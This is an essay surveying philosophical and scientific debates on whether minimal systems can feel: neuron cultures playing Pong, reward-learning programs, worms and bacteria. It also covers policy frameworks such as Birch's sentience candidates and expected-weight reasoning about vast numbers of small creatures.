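Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected living neurons to a version of Pong, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* gives the number of cells as 800,000, roughly the number of neurons in a bee's brain. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. According to *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later comparison of these cultures with reward-learning programs, using both sources helped ensure that the results did not depend on one species or one way of preparing the cells.

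The neurons grew on a grid of electrodes. The researchers sent pulses to one area to indicate where the ball was, and used firing in other areas to move the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, predictable burst of stimulation. When it missed, the culture received several seconds of random stimulation before the game restarted.

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* reports apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in control conditions. Cultures that received signals about the ball but no feedback on hits and misses did not improve in the same way. Even the cultures that received feedback still missed often.

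To explain why random stimulation should teach a neuron anything, Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, a theory developed by their co-author Karl Friston. According to this theory, living systems act in ways that keep their sensory input predictable. If misses bring random stimulation and hits bring regular pulses, a culture that makes its input more predictable will hit the ball more often.

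A simpler explanation is that noise disrupts whatever the neurons were doing. Suppose one pattern of activity in ten hits the ball, each burst of noise switches the culture to a new pattern at random, and patterns otherwise persist. The chance that the culture has found a successful pattern is about 65% after ten bursts and 88% after twenty. The culture would appear to avoid noise, although it had only stopped changing once the noise stopped. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an electrical machine called the homeostat that settled down in much this way.

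An experimenter could compare the two explanations by following each miss with perfectly regular stimulation strong enough to disrupt the neurons. If the culture still learned, predictability would not explain the learning.

### The dispute over the word "sentience"

The paper's title attributes sentience to the cultures, and Medical Xpress (2022) reported the claim that they showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan and colleagues used "sentient" to mean that the neurons responded to sensory input through internal processes that adapted. A culture could do that without feeling anything. Scientific American reports that Kagan thought the neurons showed no signs of consciousness.

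Thirty scientists responded in the same journal with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which discusses why many researchers reacted negatively to Kagan's paper despite its favourable press. Kagan's team agreed that scientists should communicate accurately, but denied overselling the work and invited others to help them settle on standard definitions.

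Other critics made claims about the cultures rather than the word. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the cultures showed "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The Prindle Institute, which publishes essays on ethics, argues that DishBrain isn't self-aware because it only receives input and provides output, as a slot machine might. A human brain also does this, so the argument needs some further difference between the two. There are many candidates, such as how the neurons are organised. Those in a bee's brain form specialised regions that combine vision, smell and memory, while those in the dish don't.

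### How close the culture comes to having no tendencies

Baldwin thought an organism without native tendencies could not live, and with respect to Pong, the culture is close to being such an organism. Its neurons inherited no response to balls or paddles, and the researchers could have swapped the signals for up and down before training began. Hitting the ball doesn't feed the cells either, because technicians supply nutrients regardless of the score.

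The neurons do have other inherited tendencies. They fire when stimulated, form connections, and strengthen or weaken those connections according to their activity. They could not learn without these abilities. If Kagan and colleagues are right, the culture also generally tends to make its input predictable, so it resembles the imagined organism with one drive. This supports Baldwin's claim that something must already make a difference to an organism before it can learn. The researchers could choose which events would bring noise, but they relied on neurons that already responded differently to noise and regular pulses.

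This general tendency leads Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, to worry that the system's design may risk causing suffering if the designers' own neuroscientific assumptions are correct. Their worry is easiest to understand if neurons do act to avoid unpredictable input. Noise then has negative functional valence for the culture, and the experiment works by imposing it after every miss. The noise can feel bad only if the culture has experiences, and improvement at Pong doesn't show whether it has any. If noise merely reshuffles the neurons' activity, even the functional valence is doubtful.

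The company behind DishBrain now sells the CL1, a device containing human neurons. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) describes its use with Doom, a much more complicated game than Pong. Harper, in *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons Just Learned How To Play*, reports that an outside programmer set this up in a week, whereas the Pong project had taken more than a year and a half. The neurons killed some enemies but played badly even for a beginner. The setup was faster mostly because the software for connecting cells to games had improved, so the shorter time is not evidence that the neurons have become more capable.

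In October 2026, *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reported that the company had used neurons to control a robot. Unlike a paddle on a screen, a robot has a body that can fall over. But the neurons would still have nothing at stake unless falling over affected them, for example by interrupting their supply of nutrients.

### A program in the light or the dark

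We know much more about how a simple program works than about how a culture of neurons does. For example, a program might control a dot on a screen. At each step, it places the dot in a light square or a dark square. It then receives a reward, which is just a number the programmer chose. The reward is −2 in the light and −5 in the dark.

The program doesn't only compare the next rewards, because one choice can affect what happens later. It learns a value for each choice, which is an estimate of all the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each reward counts for nine tenths as much as it would have done one step earlier:

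value = first reward + 0.9 × second reward + 0.81 × third reward + …

If the dot stays in the light forever, the value is −2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). The sum in brackets is 10, so the value is −20. If the dot spends one step in the dark and then stays in the light, the value is −5 + 0.9 × (−20), or −23. The program therefore chooses the light.

Now the programmer adds 10 to every reward.

| | Reward in the light | Reward in the dark | Value of staying in the light | Value of one step in the dark, then light |
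|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | −2 | −5 | −20 | −23 |
| After adding 10 | 8 | 5 | 80 | 77 |

Every value has risen by 100, because an extra 10 at each step is worth 10 × 10. Any sequence of choices in a task that never ends would gain the same amount. The light is still better than the dark by 3, so the program makes the same choices as before.

If a negative reward were pain and a positive one pleasure, the original program would be in constant pain and the new one in constant pleasure, though they behave identically. It is hard to believe that a programmer could turn pain into pleasure by adding 10 to a number in a file. So the sign of the reward cannot by itself mark pleasure or pain. Its size cannot mark how strong a feeling is either, because multiplying every reward by a thousand also leaves the program's choices unchanged, provided it always takes the option with the highest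 value.

### Where adding a constant does change behaviour

Adding 10 to the reward at each step can change what a program does if the program can end the task. Suppose a program receives −1 at every step until it goes through an exit, and nothing afterwards. Leaving at once is worth −1 and staying forever is worth −10, so the program leaves. With 10 added to the reward at each step, leaving at once is worth 9 and staying forever is worth 90, so it stays.

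In a task of this kind, having stopped has a value of zero, which suggests a way to define the neutral point. A program's situation would be bad if it would choose to end the task, and good if it would choose to continue. Similarly, a person in severe pain may prefer unconsciousness.

But the programmer also decides how much stopping is worth. If the program receives 100 on the step after it leaves, leaving is worth 9 + 0.9 × 100, or 99, and the program goes through the exit again. The zero in the original task was also a choice, though it looked like a default. Another difficulty is that many animals can suffer without being able to compare their lives with having no experiences at all.

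The extra 10 can also matter while a program is learning. Suppose the program starts by giving both squares a value of 0 and always chooses the square with the higher value. With the original rewards, the value of whichever square it tries first falls below 0, so it soon tries the other. With the larger rewards, the first square's value rises above 0 and the program never tries the other, so if it began in the dark, it would stay there. The programmer can remove this difference by starting both values at 100.

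### What else could fix the sign

A reward-learning program usually learns from its prediction error, the difference between how well things turned out and what it predicted. After each step, the program adds the reward to nine tenths of the value it predicts for the next state, then subtracts the value it had predicted for the current one. If the programmer adds 10 to every reward and 100 to every starting value, the error changes by 10 + 90 − 100, or zero. A negative reward can therefore become positive without changing the size or sign of the error.

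Prediction error is therefore a better candidate for pleasure and pain than reward. It resembles the bacterium's signal, which also tracks change from what the cell has adapted to. But if the program can no longer leave the dark, its value for the dark eventually settles at −50, and its error becomes −5 − 45 + 50, or 0. If the error were its feeling, it would then feel nothing, however low the reward, whereas people with chronic pain often expect the pain and still hurt.

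Behaviour might instead determine whether valence is positive or negative. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, writes that positive valence motivates an animal to continue, approach or repeat something, while negative valence motivates it to stop, avoid or withdraw. The dot stays in the light and leaves the dark, so by this standard light is good and dark is bad. But if the programmer adds a brighter square with a higher reward, the dot will leave the light as well. Its behaviour then shows only how the squares rank, not whether any of them is good or bad. Similarly, a person may leave a pleasant holiday for a better one, or stay with a painful dental treatment because the alternative hurts more.

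All these proposals take some standard from the program's designer or its circumstances. A hypothesis from October 2026 takes the standard from death.

### Moving towards or away from death

Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, proposes that an organism feels good when its internal signals indicate that it is moving away from death, and bad when they indicate that it is moving towards death. On this proposal, faster movement produces a stronger feeling.

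Balduzzi measures a system's distance from death by its responsiveness, or how much its actions would change if its internal settings changed slightly. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian matrix, and its overall size is written ‖J‖. At death, no change in the settings affects what the system does, so ‖J‖ is zero. He defines valence as the rate at which the logarithm of ‖J‖ changes, counting only changes that come through internal signals such as hunger or the firing of nociceptors.

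In a simplified version of his model, an animal with energy reserve *E* has responsiveness *E*/(*E* + 1). A meal that raises the reserve from 1 to 2 raises responsiveness from 0.5 to about 0.67. The same meal raises a reserve of 9 to 10, which raises responsiveness only from 0.90 to about 0.91. On the logarithmic scale, the first change in responsiveness is nearly thirty times as large, so the meal should feel much better to a hungry animal. The neutral point is no longer arbitrary, because valence is zero when the signals are steady. Adding 10 to a reward makes no difference unless it also changes the system's responsiveness through its internal signals.

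Balduzzi requires an internal signal because not all damage hurts. General anaesthesia greatly reduces a patient's responsiveness without feeling terrible, and a stroke can destroy part of the brain painlessly. In his computer model, blocking the signal from the energy reserve prevents starvation from being felt, and changing the signal while the reserve is full produces hunger. Another version simulates an injury at one of 32 locations on a body. Without receptors, the body's valence stays at zero while it loses more tissue, just as people born without nociception injure themselves without feeling pain.

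Several of these results follow from Balduzzi's definitions and from choices he made by hand, as he says, so the simulations are a limited test of his hypothesis. They show that it is consistent with some odd facts about pain, but they can't establish that the quantity he calls valence is what anybody feels. His account also has a version of the problem with prediction error, since it implies that a perfectly steady signal feels like nothing. He accepts that a pain that persisted while its signals were constant would count against his account, and suggests that strong pain lasts because the nervous system keeps becoming more sensitive.

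On this account, only a system that maintains itself can have valence. It must run down unless it acts, and its actions must be able to restore it. Balduzzi uses large language models as an example of systems that don't qualify. Their power comes through a cable, and nothing they do affects the supply. The program with the dot fails for the same reason. The Pong culture as a player seems to fail for that reason too, although each of its neurons works constantly to keep itself alive.

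Balduzzi says that a robot that returns to its charger doesn't qualify if it works perfectly until its battery dies. It does qualify if its responsiveness declines smoothly with its charge and it has learned to recharge. It would then have valence if it were also a subject of experience, which he thinks requires at least that it not divide into parts that don't affect one another. Balduzzi draws this distinction because a fading battery brings the robot closer to ceasing to function in a way that shows up in its signals and that its actions can reverse. This makes the robot more like an animal, but it doesn't necessarily make it feel anything.

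### A simulated worm

The map of the roundworm's neurons would not be enough to simulate the worm on a computer and ask whether the simulation feels what the worm feels. The experiments with barriers showed that hunger changes the worm's behaviour through tyramine and serotonin, so the simulation would need to include these chemicals, as well as the strengths of the connections and a simulated body. Without them, any difference in feeling might arise only because the simulation was a poor copy.

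A functionalist will say that a perfect simulation of a worm has whatever feelings the real worm has, because its states play all the same roles. So the functionalist should conclude that the simulation feels pain only if the worm does.

On Balduzzi's account, the copy feels nothing in either case. He says the hypothesis applies to the system he is modelling, not to his simulated body, because the computer gets its power from outside. A simulated worm might run out of simulated food while the computer kept running as before.

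Defenders of the simulation can reply that something real does run down, because the number that represents the worm's energy is a physical state of the computer's memory. When it reaches zero, the states that represent the neurons stop responding, and the simulated worm can prevent this by foraging. The real worm, like the computer, depends on energy from outside. Its foraging affects how much it gets, but we could give the simulation that ability by making the computer's power supply depend on how much the simulated worm eats. If the worm failed to eat, the computer would slow down and eventually stop.

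This change would remove most or all of Balduzzi's stated reason for excluding the simulation. But many people will find it hard to believe that rewiring a plug could create hunger. They should also doubt that the missing power connection was the only reason the original simulation felt nothing.

Another argument starts with the real worm and replaces its 302 neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. David Chalmers has argued that such replacements would not remove consciousness from a human brain. If the worm felt something at the start and nothing at the end, its feeling must have faded or suddenly disappeared while its behaviour stayed the same. Sudden disappearance isn't absurd, because small changes can have abrupt effects, as when the note from James's tube jumps an octave. But even if feeling survived every replacement, the worm would still have a gut and eat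 bacteria. Showing that feeling could also survive the loss of the body would take a further argument.

### The small-network argument

So far the question has mostly been what would make a man-made system's states good or bad, not whether the system is conscious. In 2007, Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued that most theories of consciousness have trouble with very small systems, because the features they identify with consciousness can occur in a network of a few units. Either such networks are conscious, or the theories leave something out.

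Networks of this kind are easy to sketch, and the small networks are illustrations. The theories in the table are among those that *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses to estimate how likely various systems are to be conscious.

| Theory | What it connects with consciousness | A small network that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Signals that loop back to earlier stages | Two units that excite each other |
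| Global workspace | Information that the system broadcasts to many specialised processes | Three units that compete, and a fourth that sends the winner's signal back to all of them |
| Higher-order thought | Representations of the system's own mental states | One unit that detects a light, and another that detects whether the first is active |
| Attention schema | A model of the system's own attention | A switch that lets one of two signals through, and a unit that tracks its position and helps control it |

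Some people accept that small networks are conscious, which fits integrated information theory. This position is consistent, but it implies that consciousness is very common, and it doesn't follow that any of these networks feels good or bad.

Defenders of the theories can also say that the tiny networks don't qualify. In a human brain, a global workspace makes rich information available for memory, speech and planning, while the fourth unit in the table sends a single signal to three others. This reply is reasonable, but defenders must then specify how much sharing of information is enough. Shiller and colleagues note that some versions of the same theory are more demanding than others, and that there are "fairly trivial ways of satisfying each perspective". A worm with 302 neurons might qualify under one version but not another.

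Or perhaps these theories describe only what distinguishes conscious from unconscious processes in a human brain, where everything else that consciousness needs is already present. If that is right, they may be accurate about people, but the feature they identify would not be enough to produce consciousness in a system that lacked the rest. The theories would then be incomplete, because they don't specify what else is needed, and we would have to know that to judge whether a bacterium, a worm or a program is conscious.

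Shiller and colleagues avoid the choice by treating features as evidence, so a feedback loop can make consciousness more likely without guaranteeing it. To say how much more likely, they need to judge how often unconscious systems have feedback loops too. They acknowledge that nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe which systems are conscious.

### Asking about valence first

Because consciousness is so hard to detect, McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, suggests first asking about valence, meaning whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. A system without such states isn't sentient, even if it has neutral experiences, while a system with them may or may not be sentient.

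McClelland compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can rule out colour experience without first finding out whether they are conscious. Someone may object that there is no such thing as an unconscious feeling. McClelland replies that he is asking only what a state would be like if it were conscious, a question that makes sense even if nothing unconscious counts as valence in the full sense.

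He thinks further research can reduce our uncertainty about valence but not about consciousness. The program with the dot is a problem for this view. We already know every number and rule in it, so we couldn't learn more about how it works from an experiment. We still don't know whether its reward, its value, its prediction error or none of these would feel good or bad if it were conscious, because the theories of valence disagree. Research might help settle which theory is right about people, but someone would still have to decide how that theory applies to the program.

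McClelland's approach works better when a system clearly has nothing that could count as an evaluation. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what people typed and turning them into questions. It is the simplest system that Shiller and colleagues have scored. They started with a one in six chance that it was conscious, then updated this figure based on over 200 observable traits, using thirteen theories or general outlooks. The final figure was about 0.6% overall and 3% under the most favourable outlook. Shiller and colleagues warn that these results depend heavily on the starting figure, but the evidence counted strongly against ELIZA whichever one they used.

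According to one of the thirteen outlooks, "simple valence", a system is more likely to be conscious if it shows signs of evaluating things, such as consistent preferences or trading off one goal against another. This outlook deliberately takes such signs at face value, even though designers can build systems that only appear to have feelings. On this outlook, the evidence favoured consciousness in chickens, and even in the language models of 2024.

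ELIZA's low score is little guide to minimal systems that do evaluate. The program with the dot may be one, but people dispute whether it evaluates the light and the dark or only stores numbers for them. Shiller and colleagues haven't scored it, but their approximate weights indicate how much could depend on that single judgement. Under simple valence, if evaluation were the only evidence, its presence would raise a one in six chance to about 57%, and its absence would lower it to about 6%.

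### Why functional valence is not enough

Williams argues that functional valence is necessary but not sufficient for sentience in the usual sense. He divides the requirements for functional valence into thin and thick ones. To meet the thin ones, a system must have internal states that can be positive or negative, vary in strength, come and go, and arise in a regular way from particular conditions. The program's prediction error meets all the thin requirements, but its learned value does not quite meet them, because it is more like a stored belief that the light is good than a passing feeling.

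Williams uses language models to show that meeting these requirements establishes little. In one experiment he reviews, Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze in which some squares gave positive rewards and others negative ones. The model's activity patterns for good and bad squares were nearly opposite. Strengthening the bad pattern made the model turn back more often and express less confidence in its answers. This resembles valence, but Williams points out that the patterns might instead represent preferences, or beliefs about how well the task is going. A model could represent pain without feeling it, as an actor can keep track of a character's pain.

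Beliefs and desires might matter even without feelings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that on some theories a simple reward-learning agent has beliefs if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. They also argue that a system's life can go well or badly without consciousness, though their main examples are much more complex than a dot on a screen. The dot's program could be said to want light and to believe it is in the dark. But similar reasoning might imply that a thermometer has beliefs, and philosophers such as Daniel Dennett avoid this by attributing beliefs only where they explain behaviour better than a physical description does. That standard seems to exclude the dot's program, because two stored numbers already explain everything it does.

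One of Williams's thicker requirements is that valence should motivate action in the right way. In people, it motivates attempts to change the feeling as well as the world. Someone with a headache, for example, may take a painkiller, which relieves the pain without treating its cause. The program with the dot can only move between squares and cannot act on its own prediction error. The worms that preferred a salt paired with morphine came closer to meeting the requirement if the drug's effect on their internal state attracted them, but they may have learned to seek that effect without feeling it.

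## Deciding how to treat systems that might feel

Doctors prescribe antibiotics, companies farm insects, and gardeners water live nematodes into the soil to kill slugs. They can't wait until someone discovers which of these organisms feel anything. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) therefore recommends asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, rather than whether it is sentient, because people can answer the first question from the evidence they already have.

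### Candidates, priorities and the rest

For a system to be a sentience candidate, the evidence must make its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and people must know enough about it to identify what might harm it and design precautions. An investigation priority is a plausible future candidate that human activity already affects in ways that might call for precautions if it becomes one.

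Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that an omnipotent God would fail the condition about harm, because nobody has much idea what would be bad for such a being. A bacterium would probably fail it too. *E. coli* adapts so quickly that even someone convinced it has feelings would struggle to say how to improve them for more than a few seconds.

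To decide what counts as a realistic possibility, Birch uses two ranges of opinion. The wider one, which he calls the zone of reasonable disagreement, includes every view about minds and morals that he thinks an informed person could reasonably hold. Biopsychism is in it, as long as its supporters present it as a hypothesis. The narrower range contains only views with enough evidence behind them to guide policy. On these views, sentience requires one of the following:

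- brain mechanisms that only primates have
- the neocortex, which only mammals have
- the neocortex or a structure that does the same job, such as part of a bird's brain
- the midbrain, which all vertebrates have
- the midbrain or a structure that does the same job, such as part of an insect's brain

Birch thinks scientists can agree that all five of these views deserve serious attention in practical decisions and that views outside the range do not, though he doesn't claim that scientists agree on any of the five. The view that sentience requires language is too narrow, since people who lose their language after a brain injury and later recover it can often describe what they experienced in between. The view that a spinal cord is enough for sentience is too broad. Doctors take organs from brain-dead donors whose spinal cords may still work, and Birch thinks courts are right not to consider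 the idea that such a donor still feels something.

Birch connects these categories to action through a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. He thinks every reasonable moral view accepts this duty. If a creature is a sentience candidate, anyone who puts it at risk without considering precautions is being reckless or negligent. A cook who doubts that crabs feel pain should therefore still find out why scientists think they might, and consider stunning them before boiling them.

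The precautions have to be proportionate to the risk. For Birch, this means they must be permissible in principle, do enough to reduce the risk, go no further than is reasonably necessary, and be consistent with how we handle similar risks. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to apply these tests after hearing from experts, because weighing a crab's possible pain against a cook's convenience requires a value judgement, and scientists have no special authority to make it. Sometimes the proportionate response will be to do nothing. For example, if researchers found good evidence that dust mites are sentient, we might still decide that we have no sensible way to help them.

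### Where the simplest creatures fall

Birch applies the categories to several of the creatures whose feelings are in doubt.

| Creature | Category | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult insects | Sentience candidate | They have a brain region, the central complex, that may do the job of the vertebrate midbrain, and bees show working memory and advanced learning |
| Human foetuses from the start of the second trimester | Sentience candidate | The line should follow the earliest scientifically credible estimate |
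| Insect larvae | Investigation priority | Their central complex is not fully developed |
| Nematodes | Investigation priority | There is too little evidence to guide precautions |
| Plants | Neither | There is no credible evidence that they feel |
| Single cells | Neither | They have nothing that does the job of a midbrain or forebrain |

*The edge of sentience in animals*, SelfAwarePatterns' blog summary of Birch's book, adds that Birch seems fairly confident that nematodes simply respond to stimuli. If so, they are a research priority because further work could show otherwise, and they still rank well ahead of plants and single cells.

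Birch argues that Reber and his colleagues present speculation about cells as if it were evidence. In one paper, Reber and Baluška cite only one work under the heading of decision making, a magazine article about chance variation in *E. coli* whose author playfully suggested that the bacterium has free will. Birch also thinks that complex behaviour in a cell like *Stentor* would be weak evidence about bacteria, which are built very differently.

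Apart from crickets, insect farms mainly raise larvae, such as mealworms, so many of the animals they kill are investigation priorities rather than sentience candidates like adult insects. Birch proposes that companies should need a licence to farm animals in either category if no welfare rules exist for them yet. To get one, a company would have to follow a code of good practice, and pay independent experts to write the code if there wasn't one. This would give larvae some protection before anyone had shown that they probably feel.

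### Lakhany's dilemma

In 2026 the philosopher Farhan Lakhany objected that Birch's framework cannot both guide action and stay neutral between theories of consciousness. Birch accepts biopsychism, the view that being alive is enough for consciousness, as reasonable. But before he counts something as a candidate for sentience, he requires evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant, such as a structure that works like a midbrain. In their view, a bacterium is conscious even though it has no brain.

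Birch could respond by counting as a candidate anything that some reasonable view regards as conscious. Then every living thing would be a candidate, and since people kill microbes whenever they wash their hands, the label would not help anyone decide what to do. Or he could keep his requirement for scientific evidence, but Lakhany argues that he would then be making the sort of theoretical commitment that the framework was meant to avoid.

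Lakhany is right that Birch places biopsychism within the zone of reasonable disagreement. Birch calls it "a reasonable but highly speculative hypothesis", and his map of the zone includes it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read him as excluding it, which would remove the dilemma.

The journal *Animal Sentience* lists twenty-one commentaries on Birch's summary, including Lakhany's, but no reply from Birch. His book, written before Lakhany's paper, does answer biopsychists. Birch says the narrower range is meant to capture only the views that people should act on now. He says biopsychists can accept it while hoping for better evidence for their own view, provided they admit that the view is speculative.

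This is a good answer to a biopsychist who expects future experiments to show that cells are conscious, but a poor one to Reber and his colleagues, who hold that nobody can measure consciousness from outside. If they are right, no experiment could ever make the bacterium a candidate, and waiting for evidence amounts to deciding against it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a similar objection when they ask why theories based on the midbrain should count as credible while biopsychism counts as speculation.

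Birch can point to a real difference, because evidence from damaged midbrains links consciousness to the midbrain, and no comparable evidence links it to simply being alive. But a biopsychist will reply that the midbrain evidence shows only what mammals need to be conscious. The framework therefore takes a side on what counts as evidence. This commitment is fairly modest, since people who disagree about whether the mind is physical can all accept it. Any workable policy probably needs something like it, but it settles the question for bacteria before a citizens' panel has met.

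### Multiplying small chances by large numbers

Another approach is to exclude nothing and give doubtful cases less weight. Jeff Sebo discusses this approach in *The Moral Circle* (2025). According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, he distinguishes two ways of handling uncertainty in the book. On the expected weight view, we multiply the probability of a harm by its size. On the precautionary view, we assume for practical purposes that a possible harm will occur.

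The two views can lead to different decisions. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a harm of 500 units. The expected harm is 5 units, so the expected weight view justifies accepting a loss of up to 5 units to prevent it. Someone who accepts a loss of 10 units is being cautious in a stronger sense. Although one of Sebo's chapters is called "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do", he remains neutral between the two views.

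The expected weight view avoids Lakhany's dilemma, because nobody has to decide whether a bacterium meets some minimum standard of evidence. The difficulty is that there are so many bacteria. A common estimate is about 10³⁰, a 1 followed by thirty zeros, while there are about 8 billion people. If each person has a weight of 1, the two groups balance when the chance that a bacterium feels, multiplied by the weight it would have if it did, equals

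8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10³⁰ = 8 × 10⁻²¹.

Above that figure, roughly 10⁻²⁰, bacteria matter more in total than all of humanity. It is about the chance of winning three lotteries with one ticket in each, when the odds of winning each are one in five million.

The same calculation works for other small creatures. In 2019 a team led by Johan van den Hoogen estimated that about 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes live in the top layer of the world's soil. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each creature has a one in a hundred chance of feeling and, if it does feel, counts a billionth as much as a person.

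| | Number for each person | Chance × weight at which they equal humanity | Total weight on the supposed figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 1.25 billion | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | An eightieth of humanity's |
| Soil nematodes | 55 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | About half of humanity's |
| Bacteria | 1.25 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.25 billion times humanity's |

Most people would say an insect is more likely to feel than a bacterium. If each insect has a 10% chance of feeling, and one that feels has a millionth of a person's moral weight, then the total expected moral weight of insects is about 125 times that of humanity.

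It is hard to justify giving each bacterium an expected moral weight low enough to keep bacteria's total below humanity's. Suppose someone thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that bacteria feel, and only a one in a million chance that, if they do, each matters as much as a person. Those two guesses alone put that weight at 10⁻¹⁵ of a person's or more, over a hundred thousand times too high. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that Sebo takes seriously the possibility that every moral patient has an equal stake in life.

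However, the total indicates only how much might be at stake, not what anyone should do about it. The bacterium's signal has no fixed zero, so if the bacterium feels anything, nobody knows whether its life is pleasant or unpleasant overall. If the two are equally likely and equally strong, killing bacteria does neither good nor harm on average, however many are killed. But with 10³⁰ bacteria, even a very slight reason to think that their lives are more often bad than good would make their number matter again.

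### Ways of resisting the total

One response is to ignore very small probabilities. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say a one in a trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming the harm will happen. Ignoring such chances also helps with a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you by magic with a vast amount of happiness. He can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little you believe him. Sebo calls the version with microbes "Pascal's bugging".

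Any cut-off for ignoring small risks is arbitrary, and what falls below it depends on how we divide up the risks. Suppose a town ignores all risks below one in a million, and ten factories each want to use a process with a one in two million chance of poisoning everyone. If the town considers the factories one at a time, it will approve them all, although together they create a risk of about five in a million. Such a cut-off may also not exclude bacteria, because many people would put the chance that bacteria feel well above one in a million.

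A second possibility is that a simple creature's feelings would be extremely faint. One could estimate their strength by counting neurons. The human brain has about 85 billion, so a worm with 302 would have a weight of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ relative to a human's. If soil nematodes generally have about that many neurons, together they would still outweigh humanity if the chance that they feel were above about 0.5 per cent. Bacteria would have no weight because they have no neurons, but a biopsychist denies that feeling depends on neurons.

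Neuron counts are a doubtful measure of feeling even in people. According to Birch, 69 billion of our neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and there is strong evidence that it does not generate experience. People born without one have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. A simple creature might also feel pain intensely if it has no thoughts to distract it, so the idea that simple creatures feel only faintly is a guess.

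Someone could instead refuse to add up small interests. Many people believe that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one person being tortured to death, and harms to bacteria might be like the headaches. But nearly everyone adds up harms in some cases, for instance by saving ten drowning people rather than one. A natural compromise is to add up harms only when they are of similar size.

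The compromise is hard to maintain. Suppose a harm to one individual is less bad than a harm half as great to each of three. The harm to the three is then less bad than a harm half as great as theirs to each of nine, and so on. After 63 steps, about 10³⁰ individuals each suffer about 10⁻¹⁹ of the original harm. If every step makes things worse, the last situation is worse than the first. To avoid this conclusion, someone must either say at which step it stops being right to add up harms, though no step looks special, or deny that a series of changes for the worse must end in something worse.

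Finally, one can accept the result, as Sebo does in principle. Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" was that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion" is that if we had to choose between creating humans and creating ants, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, we should create the ants. He gives practical reasons for not acting on this yet. Most insects die young, so their lives may not be good overall. And if humans survive, they might one day settle the galaxy and create far more happy creatures than they would by giving way to insects now.

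These reasons depend on circumstances that could change. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also observe that if microbes had equal weight, taking antibiotics would be monstrous, since it kills countless bacteria for the sake of one person. Anyone who finds this absurd can take that as evidence that one of the premises is false. Sebo thinks our moral faculties are outdated, and evolution indeed gave us no reason to care about microbes. But the belief that suffering is bad, and that more of it is worse, also comes from those faculties, so Sebo cannot distrust them only when they count against his conclusion.

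### Whether Birch and Sebo stop too soon

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think both philosophers adopt principles with radical implications and then retreat to moderate advice. Birch wants us to err on the side of caution, but what counts as cautious depends on which mistake we most want to avoid. Someone worried about fish would ban a fishing method on suggestive evidence that it causes pain, while someone worried about the freedom and livelihoods of people who fish would allow it until the evidence was strong.

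Birch defends his choice by arguing that wrongly denying feeling tends to do terrible harm, whereas wrongly attributing it usually does less harm, which is easier to control. His opening example is Kate Bainbridge, a patient who seemed unconscious for about five months after a brain inflammation. Nobody explained her treatment to her, and she later described the pain and fear of having her airway suctioned. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that weighing harms by their probability is enough to explain what went wrong. Pain relief would have had little downside, so even a small chance that she was conscious justified it. The case therefore doesn't support the stricter kind of caution, on which we would accept a loss of 10 units to avoid an expected harm of 5.

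Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also doubt that citizens' panels would be fair to other species, because the panels would consist of humans. If the seats on a panel reflected each species' numbers, chance of sentience and degree of sentience, insects might have about a hundred seats for every human seat. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that human interests would lose their usual priority if a visitor from space applied Birch's principles without bias towards humans.

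This is not entirely fair to Birch, because allocating seats in that way assumes that tiny interests add up, which his principles don't require. He asks which precautions are reasonable when we put a creature at risk, not how to produce the most welfare on Earth. He also doesn't think that a panel discovers the moral truth. If a panel decided that people may torture octopuses, he says he would accept the force of its decision for public policy but not for his private life. But his framework depends heavily on what counts as "proportionate". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why it would be disproportionate to raze London to save the insects and other animals that die there every year, and his principles alone don't provide an answer.

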